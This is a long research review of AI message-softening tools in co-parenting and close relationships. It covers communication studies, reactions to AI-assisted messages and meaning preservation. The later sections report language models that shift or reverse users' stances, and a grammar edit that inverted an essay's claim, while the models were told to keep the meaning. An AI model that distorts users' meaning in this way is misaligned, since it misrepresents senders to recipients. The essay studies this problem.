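### The case for a gentle start

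All of these tools assume that a softer message is a better one. The best-known evidence for this comes from John Gottman's laboratory studies of married couples. For *Predicting Divorce among Newlyweds from the First Three Minutes of a Marital Conflict Discussion*, Carrère and Gottman (1999) filmed 124 newlywed couples discussing a disagreement and coded the emotions they showed. The first three minutes predicted, better than chance, which couples would divorce over the next six years. Those who later divorced had started with more negative and less positive emotion. Therapists in this tradition teach a "softened start-up", which means raising a complaint without blame or contempt.

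This fits the idea behind interception, since the opening message is the most important one to catch. But the couples who opened gently may have done so because they were already happier. Lavner, Karney and Bradbury (2016), in *Does Couples' Communication Predict Marital Satisfaction, or Does Marital Satisfaction Predict Communication?*, followed 431 newlywed couples from low-income neighbourhoods. Satisfied couples communicated better at any given time, but good communication didn't consistently predict later satisfaction. If gentle wording is mostly a result of a good marriage, software that supplies it will help couples less than the divorce predictions suggest.

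Training studies are better evidence of cause because they change how people communicate and then measure the results. The NVC programmes that Chan and colleagues cite helped couples. But couples who take a course together also set aside time for each other and learn that both want things to improve, neither of which happens when someone taps "Apply to Draft".

### When directness works better

Other longitudinal research is less reassuring. In *Regulating Partners in Intimate Relationships* (2009), Overall and colleagues filmed 61 couples discussing things they wanted to change about each other, then followed them for a year. They classified the partners' behaviour as positive or negative and as direct or indirect. Reasoning about the problem and proposing solutions is positive and direct, blaming and demanding is negative and direct, and using affection or humour to play the problem down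 is positive and indirect.

Right after the discussion, people thought the positive, indirect approach had gone relatively well and the direct approaches had gone badly. But over the next 12 months, both direct approaches, including the negative one, predicted more of the desired change, as reported by the partner who was supposed to change. The positive, indirect approach didn't predict any.

McNulty and Russell (2010), in *When "Negative" Behaviors Are Positive*, examined satisfaction in two longitudinal studies of newlyweds. Among couples with minor problems, those who blamed, commanded and rejected each other more during discussions became less satisfied over time. Among couples with severe problems, satisfaction declined less in those who did this more, apparently because their problems became less severe. Indirect hostility, such as hinting at blame, had no such benefit.

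SpeakSoftly's definition of a destructive message includes commands and accusations, but these behaviours seemed to help couples with serious problems.

In *What Type of Communication during Conflict Is Beneficial for Intimate Relationships?* (2017), Overall and McNulty tried to reconcile the two bodies of evidence. They argue that direct opposition helps when a problem is serious and the partner is able to change, because it shows that change is needed, but it can do harm when the partner is too insecure or defensive to respond well. Affection and validation help when a problem is minor, when nobody can fix it, or when the partner's defensiveness would prevent a productive discussion. They can do harm when a serious problem needs attention, by hiding how serious it is.

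Whether a blunt message would help with Mia's father depends on why he keeps missing pickups. If he doesn't take them seriously, a blunt message may change his behaviour. If his employer moved his shift and he already feels like a failure as a parent, blame can't get him to the school on time and may well make him stop answering.

These studies have limits too. The researchers watched couples talk face to face, where a look or a touch can soften a harsh remark, but texts lack those cues. The couples were together and mostly young, so the results may not hold for divorced parents. The results are also correlations, and people who confront a partner about a serious problem may differ in other ways from people who let it go, such as in believing that the partner can change. The findings do not justify threats or abuse.

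### What this means for a tool that softens everything

The SpeakSoftly trial tested softer wording under conditions that favour it, because the researchers removed the most serious topics and asked people how the conversation had gone immediately afterwards. In Overall and colleagues' study, the soft approach also looked best immediately after the conversation. A rewriting tool could therefore score well in trials like this while making people less likely to change their behaviour over the following year.

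But a message can be both gentle and direct. Proposing a solution was as good a predictor of change as blaming, so a tool may be able to soften a message without making it less effective. The NVC version of the Mia message is still direct because it asks her father to say by noon if he can't make it. "I'd really like us to find a routine that works for everyone" isn't direct, since he could agree and change nothing, but a tone checker might well score it higher.

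It is unclear whether calm wording can convey the seriousness of a problem as well as anger does, though "If this happens again, I will contact my lawyer" suggests that it can. Nobody seems to have tested this with AI rewrites, but researchers could easily do so by asking recipients how serious they think the problem is.

A tool that followed this research would soften some messages much more than others, depending on how serious the problem is, whether the recipient can do anything about it, and how he tends to react to criticism. SpeakSoftly's interception check seems to read only the new message, which isn't enough to determine any of these. The simplest fix may be to ask the sender a question such as "Does this need to change, or are you just annoyed?" Her answer would help determine whether to leave the message sharp, and she may know it even when she's angry.

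Softening everything is most dangerous over many messages. If a tool uses the same pleasant tone to tell Mia's father about a forgotten lunchbox and a fifth missed pickup, he can't tell from the tone which problem might end up in court.

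## Do recipients value a message that AI helped to write?

Recipients often respond better to AI's wording than to what people write unaided, as long as they don't know or suspect that AI was involved. A patient, specific text about the missed pickup might well improve Mia's father's opinion of her mother, until he found out that ChatGPT had written it.

### Using AI and seeming to use it

People can react in opposite ways to partners who use AI suggestions and partners who only seem to use them. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) had 219 pairs of online workers discuss a policy issue in a messaging app. The researchers randomly gave some of them Google's "smart replies", short suggested answers that they could send with a tap. Nobody could see whether their partner had the feature or which messages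 came from it.

Afterwards, participants rated their partners and guessed how often they had used smart replies. To estimate the effect of actual use, the researchers compared people whose partners had the feature with people whose partners didn't, then adjusted for how much the partners used it. Actual use made partners seem more cooperative (p = 0.018) and made people feel closer to them (p = 0.007). But the more someone *thought* their partner used smart replies, the less cooperative and more domineering the partner seemed. These guesses were only weakly correlated with actual use (r = 0.22), so some people were presumably judged more harshly for smart replies they had never sent.

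The benefit of smart replies has experimental support, but suspecting a partner of using them is only correlated with disliking that partner. The dislike may come first, as when someone finds a partner curt and decides that a machine is answering. Smart replies also made up only about 14% of messages, and they are much cruder than a rewritten complaint. Their benefit may simply come from their cheerfulness, since in a second experiment with 291 pairs, conversations had a more negative tone when the researchers supplied negative suggestions than when they supplied positive ones.

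### Feeling heard

In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak varied who wrote a reply and, separately, who participants thought had written it. Some people read AI's words believing they came from a person, and others read a person's words believing they came from AI. AI's replies made people feel more heard than replies from untrained people, but believing a reply came from AI made them feel less heard. Outside raters found that AI was better at focusing on emotional support without adding too many practical suggestions.

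Wakslak says in USC Marshall's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Can Help People Feel Heard* that the two effects essentially cancelled each other out. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that people felt equally heard by AI and by a person when the labels were accurate.

The AI in this experiment replied on its own account, not on behalf of someone who was supposed to care about the participants. The result may not apply to a man who always answers his sister's troubles with advice and now sends her ChatGPT's reply instead. If he admits it, the better wording might make up for the admission. But even if she would accept comfort from a chatbot, she might resent her brother for using one to comfort her.

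Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a situation closer to the brother's in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*. In nine studies with 6,282 people, AI wrote every reply to the participants' emotional situations, but the researchers attributed some replies to humans. Participants found those replies more empathetic and supportive than the ones attributed to AI, but less so if they suspected, without being prompted, that AI had helped write them. The effects came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care, which an empathy tool tends to add.

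Rubin and colleagues also found that people who wanted emotional engagement consistently chose a human over AI. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports a similar preference, so people want more than good wording.

### How suspicious recipients are

Recipients seem to suspect little when nobody tells them how a message was written. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex, such as a thank-you note from a close friend or an application for a nanny job. ChatGPT had written all the emails. The researchers told one group that Alex had written every word, another that Alex had generated the whole email with AI and changed nothing, and a third that it could be either. They told a fourth group nothing about the email's origin. Everyone then rated Alex on ten traits, including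 sincerity and thoughtfulness, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score that averages about zero.

Alex scored 0.39 when presented as the email's human author and −0.94 when presented as an AI user, a very large difference (d = 1.69). People who were told nothing about the email's origin gave Alex 0.43, close to the human-author score, while those told it could have been written by a person or with AI gave 0.13. For comparison, the empathy assistant HAILEY improved replies by d = 0.24, although the two studies measured different things.

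Zhu and Molnar use that last figure to estimate how suspicious people were. They assume that an unsure reader averages the two known cases, weighted by how likely each one seems:

impression when unsure = (chance of human × 0.39) + (chance of AI × −0.94)

An impression of 0.13 then implies that participants saw about a 19% chance that AI wrote the email. Zhu and Molnar find this strikingly low, because 46% of the participants had themselves used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. But that figure includes light edits and people who did it once. The chance that AI wrote all of any particular email must be far lower than 46%, so 19% may not be naive at all. People who weren't reminded about AI showed no suspicion at all, which is better evidence of naivety.

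Frequent AI use doesn't seem to make people more suspicious. According to The Conversation, this experiment and a second one had more than 1,300 participants in total. Those who used AI at least every other day were no more suspicious by default, and when they knew that AI had written a message, they penalised the sender only slightly less. Molnar told PsyPost that academics may not be typical, since looking out for AI has become part of their job. But the first experiment dates from November 2024, and people may have become more suspicious since.

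### Effort as a signal

A common explanation for the penalty is that effort signals what the sender feels. A handwritten apology, for example, is stronger evidence of remorse than a text message because it takes longer and is harder to fake. With AI, a careful apology takes little effort whether or not the sender is sorry, so the recipient learns less from it.

If this explanation is right, AI help should also weaken the evidence that an unkind message gives about its sender. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a message from an imaginary friend called John. Some participants saw a note that AI had helped write parts of it.

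In the first study, 119 people rated how likely a warm person and a cold person would be to communicate as John did. The researchers divided the warm person's rating by the sum of both. Ratings of 6 and 2 give 0.75, which makes the message evidence of warmth, while equal ratings give 0.5, which makes it evidence of neither warmth nor coldness. John's apology averaged 0.75 without the note and 0.50 with it. The average for a message blaming the participant rose from 0.39 to 0.50 with the note, but this change wasn't statistically significant.

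In the second study, 280 people rated how warm John seemed on a seven-point scale:

| John's message | No note about AI | Note about AI | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 | Yes |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 | Yes |
| Brag | 4.08 | 4.31 | No |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 | No |

The note clearly hurt the warm messages more than the cold ones, which a general dislike of AI users wouldn't explain. The evidence that AI makes a blaming sender look better is much weaker, because neither study found a significant improvement.

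This is a problem for tools that soften messages, because they turn blame, which loses nothing when the recipient learns that AI helped, into the kind of message that loses the most. Even so, John seemed warmer when he apologized with the note than when he blamed without it. The comparison is rough because the two messages came from different situations, but an openly AI-assisted message may still be received better than an angry one that the sender wrote alone.

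John's ratings for warm messages fell even though participants explained his behaviour quite generously. Of the 145 reasons the researchers identified in these explanations, 73 were that he needed help finding the words and only nine concerned his character.

In the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, Scott Claessens and his colleagues describe six preregistered studies in which 3,935 British participants judged people for handing tasks to AI. Participants were far more critical of using AI for love letters, apologies or wedding vows than for code or schedules. AI users seemed lazier, less caring, less authentic and less trustworthy, even if they had finished the work themselves, given good reasons and been honest about it. Claessens and his colleagues argue that people value effort partly because it suggests that the sender cares about the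 task and that the result is authentically their own.

Participants in both sets of studies were judging invented people, so the size of the penalty may be quite different between spouses or relatives.

### Greeting cards, friends and translators

*Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine's Day could be disastrous* (Givi, Kirk and Hass, 2026) describes five experiments in which people imagined sending heartfelt messages to loved ones. They felt guilty about using AI but not about buying a card with a printed message, because everyone knows that the sender didn't write it. Senders, at least, see nothing wrong with a card that takes hardly any writing, even though the effort argument seems to predict that people would dislike getting one.

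A defender of the effort argument can accept this. A card signals little effort, but the recipient can judge that effort accurately because she knows roughly what choosing and posting a card involves. An AI poem can mislead her because it looks like an evening's work. But Claessens found that being honest about using AI doesn't solve the problem, so false appearances can't be all of it. Recipients apparently expect personal effort in a love letter and mind its absence.

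Help from a friend is a better comparison, because it can be just as hidden. Givi and colleagues found that having a friend secretly write the message caused as much guilt as having AI write it. Recipients may also see little difference. Ohio State University's *Liu Published in the Journal of Social and Personal Relationships* (2023) reports that Liu, Kang and Wei compared the two kinds of help in close relationships and found no significant difference in how much effort the other person seemed to make or how satisfied people were with the relationship. *Human 2.0?*, a review of the research, likewise concludes that people object less to AI itself than to the sender outsourcing personal effort.

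The comparison with a friend still poses a problem for the effort argument. Asking a friend takes time and can be embarrassing. One man interviewed for *From Content to Strategy* (Wan and Hwang, 2026) said that asking people for help made him feel he owed them a favour, which never happened with AI. If the effort argument is right, recipients should give the sender some credit for this extra trouble. Liu and colleagues found no significant sign that they do, though this doesn't prove there is no difference.

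The argument is stronger for translation. Zhu and Molnar cite an experiment by Glikson and Asscher in which people found an apology written with AI's help less sincere and were less willing to forgive the sender. Both effects were smaller when AI had only translated the message or corrected its grammar. A sender who uses AI only to translate still has to work out what to apologise for, which is the effort that matters most to the person who was hurt.

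Dyslexia should also count as a good reason to use AI. A man with dyslexia may spend an hour on a message that his wife would write in five minutes, and even with AI's help he may put in more effort than she would. She probably knows this, but a new colleague wouldn't. Claessens accepts dyslexia as a possible exception, although good reasons didn't remove the penalty in his studies.

### Empathy fog

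Wolfe and colleagues use the idea of empathy fog to describe what recipients lose when they can't read the signal. AI, they say, can hide whether the sender chose the words deliberately or sent "the equivalent of an eloquent auto-reply". It can also hide whether the sender was really paying attention, is open to the recipient's needs, and has the feelings that the message describes. One trainer they interviewed said that, as AI spreads, part of her doubts "it's even you".

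Zhu and Molnar's results suggest that few recipients are yet unsure whether AI wrote a message. People who had no reminder about AI seemed quite sure, wrongly, that Alex had written the email. Wolfe and colleagues' participants were taking part in research on communication technology, so AI was much more likely to be on their minds. Their interviews and sketches are evidence that some people have this worry, but not of how common it is.

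Wolfe and colleagues also claim that senders who skip the work of writing can't be sure how present they were in the exchange, or how much they invested in it. Even if the message describes their feelings accurately, it doesn't bring the closeness that comes from working on it.

This is plausible for someone who taps a button and sends whatever appears. It's less convincing for someone who rejects four drafts because none sounds right, since they know how much effort they made. The nearest evidence is a study of authorship by Draxler and colleagues, summarised in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026), which found that writers feel little ownership of AI-generated text but still declare themselves its authors. Senders could similarly be certain of their affection while feeling that the words aren't their own.

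### Why senders feel guilty

Guilt is better documented than uncertainty. In her doctoral dissertation, *Greed, Guilt, and Generative AI* (2026), Danielle Hass attributes senders' guilt to a sense of dishonesty. People felt guiltier when the message was for someone close, and less guilty when it was never delivered. The second result supports her explanation, because an undelivered love letter took just as little effort to generate but deceived nobody.

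Hass told the Associated Press, in the report that ABC News carried, that people who had used AI before felt just as guilty as those who hadn't. Her participants only imagined using AI in the study, though, and real users may excuse themselves by, for example, thinking of it as just a translator.

Senders feel guilty about misleading someone, so they might expect that admitting they used AI would fix the problem. But recipients also seem to mind the lack of effort, which the admission only brings to their attention.

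### Whether to tell the recipient

Mia's mother therefore faces a dilemma about whether to disclose that AI helped. If she says nothing, Mia's father will probably assume she wrote the message herself and respond to its warmth, but his good opinion will be based partly on a mistake. If she tells him, she loses some or all of the benefit that made the tool worth using.

The experiments described here probably understate the risk of not disclosing AI help, because none measures what happens when someone finds out after months of messages. They end once participants give their ratings, which makes silence look like the better strategy. In a marriage, the truth can come out later, as it did for the wife who discovered that ChatGPT had written her husband's cards and had to reconsider months of apologies at once. In Zhu and Molnar's experiment, people learned about the AI before they had any relationship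 with Alex to reconsider.

The same experiments may overstate how much senders lose by disclosing that they used AI. They mostly compare one text under two labels, which assumes the sender could have written the same words alone. Someone who uses AI because he can't do that has to choose between an AI-assisted apology and his own clumsy one. Yin, Jia and Wakslak's experiment is more relevant to him because it compares AI's replies with replies people wrote themselves, and the two did equally well when the labels were accurate.

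A provider could disclose possible AI use itself instead of leaving that decision to the sender, as OurFamilyWizard did with the general notice in its ToneMeter AI trial. This resembles telling Zhu and Molnar's participants that either a human or AI could have written an email, which moderately lowered their opinion of Alex (d = 0.43) compared with when they knew the author was human. The notice spares the sender from having to admit to using AI, but any resulting loss of regard falls equally on a parent who writes every message herself and one who taps "Apply to Draft" every time.

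Couples can agree that both of them may use AI in difficult conversations without announcing it each time. This removes most of the deceit, but either one would then have reason to wonder whether AI helped write any unusually good message.

### Whether partial help costs less

Most people who use AI for a sensitive message change its output before sending it, but recipients may value the message less even if they know AI helped with only part of it. John's apology seemed much less warm when his note said that AI had helped with "parts of" his message. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people found medical advice less empathetic if it supposedly came from AI (d = 0.27) or from a human working with AI (d = 0.26) than if it supposedly came from a human alone.

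Recipients may value a message less partly because they take "I used AI for this" to mean that AI wrote all of it. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that 4,976 readers in the US and the UK trusted headlines less when they were labeled as AI-generated, even when the headlines were true and written by humans, because readers assumed that AI had written them entirely.

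A more specific description could help. From "I wrote this and had AI check the grammar," the recipient can tell who decided what to say, and Glikson and Asscher's apology experiment suggests that people are more forgiving of such limited help. Showing the work might also help, since *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* cites research in which people valued a service more when they were shown the work behind it. Mia's mother could say, "I was too angry to write this properly, so I got help, but I changed it until it said what I meant." Whether that would work on Mia's father is uncertain.

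People may also object less when AI gives advice and the sender writes the message. Meng and colleagues (2025), in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*, compared support messages written by a human alone, by AI alone, by a human whose words AI then modified, and by a human with AI guidance. According to Wan and Hwang's summary, people considered AI guidance more helpful and authentic than AI modification or generation, because senders kept their own voice. This is a reason to prefer coaching to the suggested rewrites that most co-parenting apps offer.

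In Wan and Hwang's 26 interviews, people often saw someone's use of AI for reflection and strategy as a sign of care. Many said they turned to AI only after running out of other ideas, so they used it in addition to their own effort. But all the interviewees had used AI this way and were between 19 and 30. People who would never do so might judge it less favorably.

### If everyone starts to expect AI

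Norms may change in the sender's favour. USC Marshall reports that people who felt more positive about AI penalised its replies less, and Wang and Luppi see signs that people are starting to consider a message authentic if the sender has the feeling it expresses, even if someone else chose the words. By that standard, a husband who means his AI-written apology isn't being dishonest. Wang and Luppi add that many people still reject this standard, and the guilt that experienced users report suggests that getting used to AI won't be enough to change their minds.

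Suspicion may also spread, which would hurt people who don't use AI. In Zhu and Molnar's formula, an honest writer's loss equals the chance that readers assign to AI use multiplied by the penalty for it. If readers came to think that half of all messages were entirely AI-generated, and the penalty stayed the same, their impression of someone who had written every word would fall from 0.39 to about −0.28. If suspicion doubled but the penalty halved, honest writers would lose as much as they do now.

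Anat Perry, one of Rubin's co-authors, warns in BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* that words may come to feel hollow as people begin to assume that AI generates every message. A son who spends an evening on a letter to his mother might then have to phone her as well to convince her that he wrote it.

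## Does the rewritten message keep the sender's meaning?

Mia's father may not care who worded the message, but he needs to be able to tell from it what her mother meant. OurFamilyWizard says that its Writing Assistant doesn't change the sender's meaning. Meaning preservation is the degree to which a rewritten message keeps the original's content and purpose, and a rewrite can keep some parts of the meaning while losing others.

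### What survives a rewrite

A rewrite can change at least five aspects of a message's meaning separately. The topic is what the message is about, and the factual content is what it claims happened. The stance is the sender's position, for example on who is to blame. The emotional force is which feeling the message conveys and how strongly. The speech act is what the sender does by sending the message, such as warning, refusing, apologising or requesting.

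The mother originally wrote, "You forgot to collect Mia again. Once more and I call my lawyer." The table compares this with three rewrites from earlier sections: the direct version, the NVC version that asks for notice by noon, and the ChatGPT draft about finding "a routine that works for everyone".

| Part of the meaning | Original | Direct version | NVC version | ChatGPT draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
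| Topic | A missed pickup | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Factual content | He forgot this pickup, and has missed others | Drops "forgot" | Drops "forgot", adds that she was worried | Drops the earlier pickups, adds that Mia was disappointed |
| Stance | He is to blame | He is responsible | His absence is a problem | They have a problem to solve together |
| Emotional force | Anger | Coldness | Worry | Friendliness |
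| Speech act | Accusation and warning | Warning | Request | Invitation to talk |

All three versions keep the topic, so all would pass a check like the one in the gun-policy experiment. Only the direct version keeps the warning. A father who reads the ChatGPT draft cannot tell from it that a lawyer could get involved after another missed pickup.

The philosopher John Searle separated what an utterance is about (its propositional content) from what the speaker is doing with it (its illocutionary force). *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) illustrates this with "Turn the music down". Adding "please" or asking "Could you turn the music down?" weakens the command to a request, and "The music is too loud" leaves the listener to infer the request. A rewrite can weaken the mother's warning in the same way. "I've been wondering whether to talk to a lawyer" still mentions the lawyer, but the father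 no longer learns what will happen if he misses another pickup.

Many common forms of politeness have this effect. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) lists several, including making a request sound small, sounding pessimistic about the answer, and leaving out the people involved, as in "There appears to be a misunderstanding." These work well when someone is asking a favour. But "I don't suppose you could collect Mia on Thursday?" makes the father's turn sound like a favour, and "There appears to have been a mix-up about pickup" leaves out who failed to turn up.

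Making a message more polite doesn't always change its meaning this much. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 13 remarks that AI players made in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles and accusations. Each remark got a blunt, a friendly, a deferential and an indirect version. Two of the researchers then judged the 49 rewrites that passed the system's automatic checks on meaning. Both thought the meaning had survived in 92% of the deferential versions, 85% of the friendly ones, 70% of the blunt ones and 8% of the indirect ones.

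These are small numbers, and the two judges barely agreed about meaning (kappa 0.14, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), with one finding far more losses than the other. Still, the gap between 92% and 8% is too large to be explained by a strict judge. "Could you please be on time for Mia?" probably keeps the sender's meaning, but "Mia gets so tired when she has to wait" may not. The automatic checks had approved both kinds of rewrite.

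### Why a high similarity score can hide a lost threat

Researchers have studied this problem mostly in detoxification, which means rewriting offensive text to make it inoffensive. According to *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (Protasov, Babakov and colleagues, 2025), researchers usually score each rewrite on whether the toxicity is gone, the content is still there and the text reads well, then multiply the three scores.

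The content score usually comes from embeddings. A model turns each text into a long list of numbers, which we can picture as an arrow, so that texts about similar things get arrows that point in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Identical texts score 1, and unrelated ones usually score much lower. But the direction of the arrow depends heavily on the topic and the words. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example about research grants. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96, while negating the sentence gave a higher similarity, 0.98, even though it reversed the meaning.

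Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a working safety check meant to detect when a rewritten instruction had changed meaning. The check flagged any rewrite whose similarity score fell below 0.60. It caught none of the 56 meaning-breaking edits Frias tested. "Withhold the study drug" scored 0.96 against "Administer the study drug". The 56 edits all scored above 0.83, while 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99, so moving the threshold wouldn't have helped much.

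This happens because reversing an instruction often takes one word, while restating it faithfully in new language changes nearly all of them. Frias found that the check was especially bad at noticing weakened obligations, such as "must" becoming "should". Softening tools routinely make similar changes. If a father writes "You must have her home by six" and the tool changes it to "You should", the score will barely change, but the mother may reasonably conclude that seven is fine.

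Frias worked alone with small test sets, and some other embedding models did considerably better at telling reversals from paraphrases. But *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2025) provides independent evidence of the same weakness. The researchers built 500 test rewrites. For each original, they made one version that changed the style a lot but kept the content, and another that changed the style a little but introduced an error. In one example, China's president lunches with the Brazilian first lady instead of the Brazilian president. Embedding similarity had almost no correlation (0.01) with human ratings of how well the content was preserved. When the researchers instead asked a large language model, Llama 3 70B, to rate the content and told it which change of style to expect, the correlation was 0.82.

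So a provider that wants to check its rewrites should probably use a language model as the judge. But the planted errors were mostly swapped, missing or invented information. A judge that detects the wrong dinner guest may still miss a warning that has become a suggestion, particularly if it treats the warning as part of the style it was supposed to remove.

Some instructions make that confusion very likely. The prompt published in *Text Detoxification* (2025) tells a model to remove threats, intimidation and impolite expressions while preserving the original meaning and emotional tone. If the model counts the lawyer in the Mia message as a threat, it can't do both. *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (2025) treats anger, sarcasm and dissatisfaction as part of what a writer means. Even the strongest of the 17 models tested had trouble keeping those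 feelings without becoming too polite.

Human judgment is the usual standard for all these measures, but the raters whose answers Protasov and colleagues used only said yes or no to whether the meaning had survived, so their answers can't show what was lost. The raters also didn't know the people who wrote the texts. The mother could say whether a rewrite still means what she meant, and in most co-parenting apps she can check, but she has to spot the missing warning while she is angry and in a hurry.

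### What happens when AI "improves" a post

A third way to measure a change in meaning is to check whether the writer's stance has shifted. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), from the Oxford Internet Institute and the Hasso Plattner Institute, did this on a large scale in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. They asked language models to improve people's posts on contested topics, or to draft posts from people's arguments, and told the models to keep the user's voice and meaning.

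An early version of the study covered four open models. *AI writing tools don't always preserve meaning* (Price, 2026) reported that three of them consistently shifted posts in one direction, while Alibaba's Qwen3-8B stayed largely neutral. Qwen3-8B no longer looks neutral in the current version, which covers 13 topics and nine models from five families, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

The researchers scored each text's stance from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing its embedding with the average embeddings of posts that people had labelled "against" and "in favour". This avoids the weakness of plain similarity scores because it measures which side a text resembles more instead of how closely it resembles the original. For two of the models, the table shows how often a rewritten post ended up on the opposite side from the original.

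| Topic of the post | Gemma 3 12B: against to in favour | Gemma 3 12B: in favour to against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against to in favour | GPT-5.6 Luna: in favour to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Abortion | 16.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

One user mocked a UN post about melting ice with "SO ALARMING" and a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. A small Mistral model treated the sarcasm as literal and produced a sincere post calling for climate action. A model could make the same mistake with "Great, thanks for letting me know" from a parent who has just waited an hour.

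Most people would notice a reversal like that before posting, so Tsirtsis and colleagues left the reversed posts out of their main analysis. With Gemma 3 12B, the remaining posts still shifted significantly on average on every topic, and the shift was towards "in favour" on all but atheism. People are less likely to catch these smaller changes. In Huq and colleagues' chat-room study, participants hardly ever edited the AI suggestions they used.

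I trust the direction of these results more than the exact percentages, because no human readers checked the rewrites and the classifiers got about 13% of the original posts wrong. The prompts asked for posts that were improved, polished or more engaging, not for gentler private messages, so we can't use the study to judge whether AI leans towards one parent in a quarrel about pickups. It does show that telling a model to keep the meaning isn't enough to make it do so.

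AI rewriting can also change the meaning of essays. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, gave three models 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, asked to correct only the grammar, changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". The paper's broader measurements of changed meaning rely on embeddings, so examples like this one are better evidence. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31–56%. That loss matters more in a quarrel than in an essay, because "you" and "I" show who did what.

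### How small changes add up

Tsirtsis and colleagues also modelled what happens when many people's posts pass through the same AI. In their model, each person's new opinion is a mixture of the opinion they started with and the opinions they read:

new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion they read, after AI editing

Here λ is the person's stubbornness. In the simplest case, the AI pulls every opinion towards some fixed point and keeps a share *m* of the original distance from it. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced, then

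long-run shift = one-off shift × (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

If the AI keeps 90% of the distance (*m* = 0.9), the average opinion eventually moves about 1.9 times as far as a single round of editing would move it when λ is 0.3, and about 4.7 times as far when λ is 0.1. The edits accumulate because people adjust to what they read, write their next post from the adjusted opinion, and have the AI edit that post too. In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 81,000 users, with 60% of them using the AI, the shift in opinion about abortion was up to 8.9 times the bias from a single round of editing.

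The formula applies even to two people who influence only each other. If a tool makes every message about missed pickups sound slightly less serious, then under the model, the parents' average view of the problem will drift the same way. That seems too strong for Mia's mother, who saw her daughter waiting and doesn't need a text to know that it mattered. It's more plausible for the father, who mostly learns how serious the problem is from the mother's messages.

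To study AI that explains messages to readers, the researchers also recreated X's "Explain this post" feature, which uses Grok, and ran it on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. Grok's comments supported the pro-choice posts 35% of the time and the pro-life posts more than half the time. The difference came mainly from one line in X's instructions, about challenging mainstream narratives "if necessary". Without that line, the bias was no longer statistically significant. BestInterest's filter also comments on incoming messages, so a single line in its instructions could in principle affect which parent seems unreasonable.

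### Whose messages get flagged

Automated systems that detect hostility make more errors with some groups' language than with others'. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, review a decade of evidence that these systems judge harm largely by vocabulary. In research by Sap and colleagues, models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Human labelling was part of the cause, since annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive once they knew its probable dialect. In another study, a system scored many prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists because it treated affectionate mock insults as real ones.

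Older classifiers are still in use, and *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that one popular model scored African American English as 1.8 times more toxic on average. Large language models have a related problem. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models on real tweets and their standard English translations. The two versions got different sentiment labels in 15% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model. All six also preferred to continue the tweets in standard English. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six chose "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room".

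None of these researchers tested a co-parenting app. If the apps share the bias, a mother who writes in African American English would get more warnings than an equally angry mother who writes in standard English, and the suggested rewrites would sound less like her. The father has known her for years and might take the sudden standard English as a sign that she has turned cold, or that a lawyer wrote the message. Custody X Change puts flagged words in bold in its reports, so the bias could also carry over into a custody dispute.

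The choice of language variety can change how much of a complaint survives. *AraDetox* (2026) compares rewrites of harmful Arabic posts into several dialects and into Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety. Sentiment models classified nearly three-quarters of the originals as negative. The standard versions lost the most negativity, while the dialect versions kept more of the criticism and disagreement. Abdulhai and colleagues cite research by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI help pulled people's writing towards Western styles. A tool meant to make a son sound open about his feelings could make him sound blunt if his family shows respect by never stating a complaint outright.

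Sabadin and colleagues argue that systems should look for harmful behaviour, such as isolating someone or demanding secrecy, instead of harmful words. They present this as a hypothesis they haven't yet tested, and two of them work for a company that sells online safety technology. Their point that current systems miss harmful messages with no harmful words in them is harder to dispute. "Don't tell your mum about our chats" contains no rude words, but it is sinister from an unknown adult and harmless from an older brother planning a surprise.

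### Coercive control

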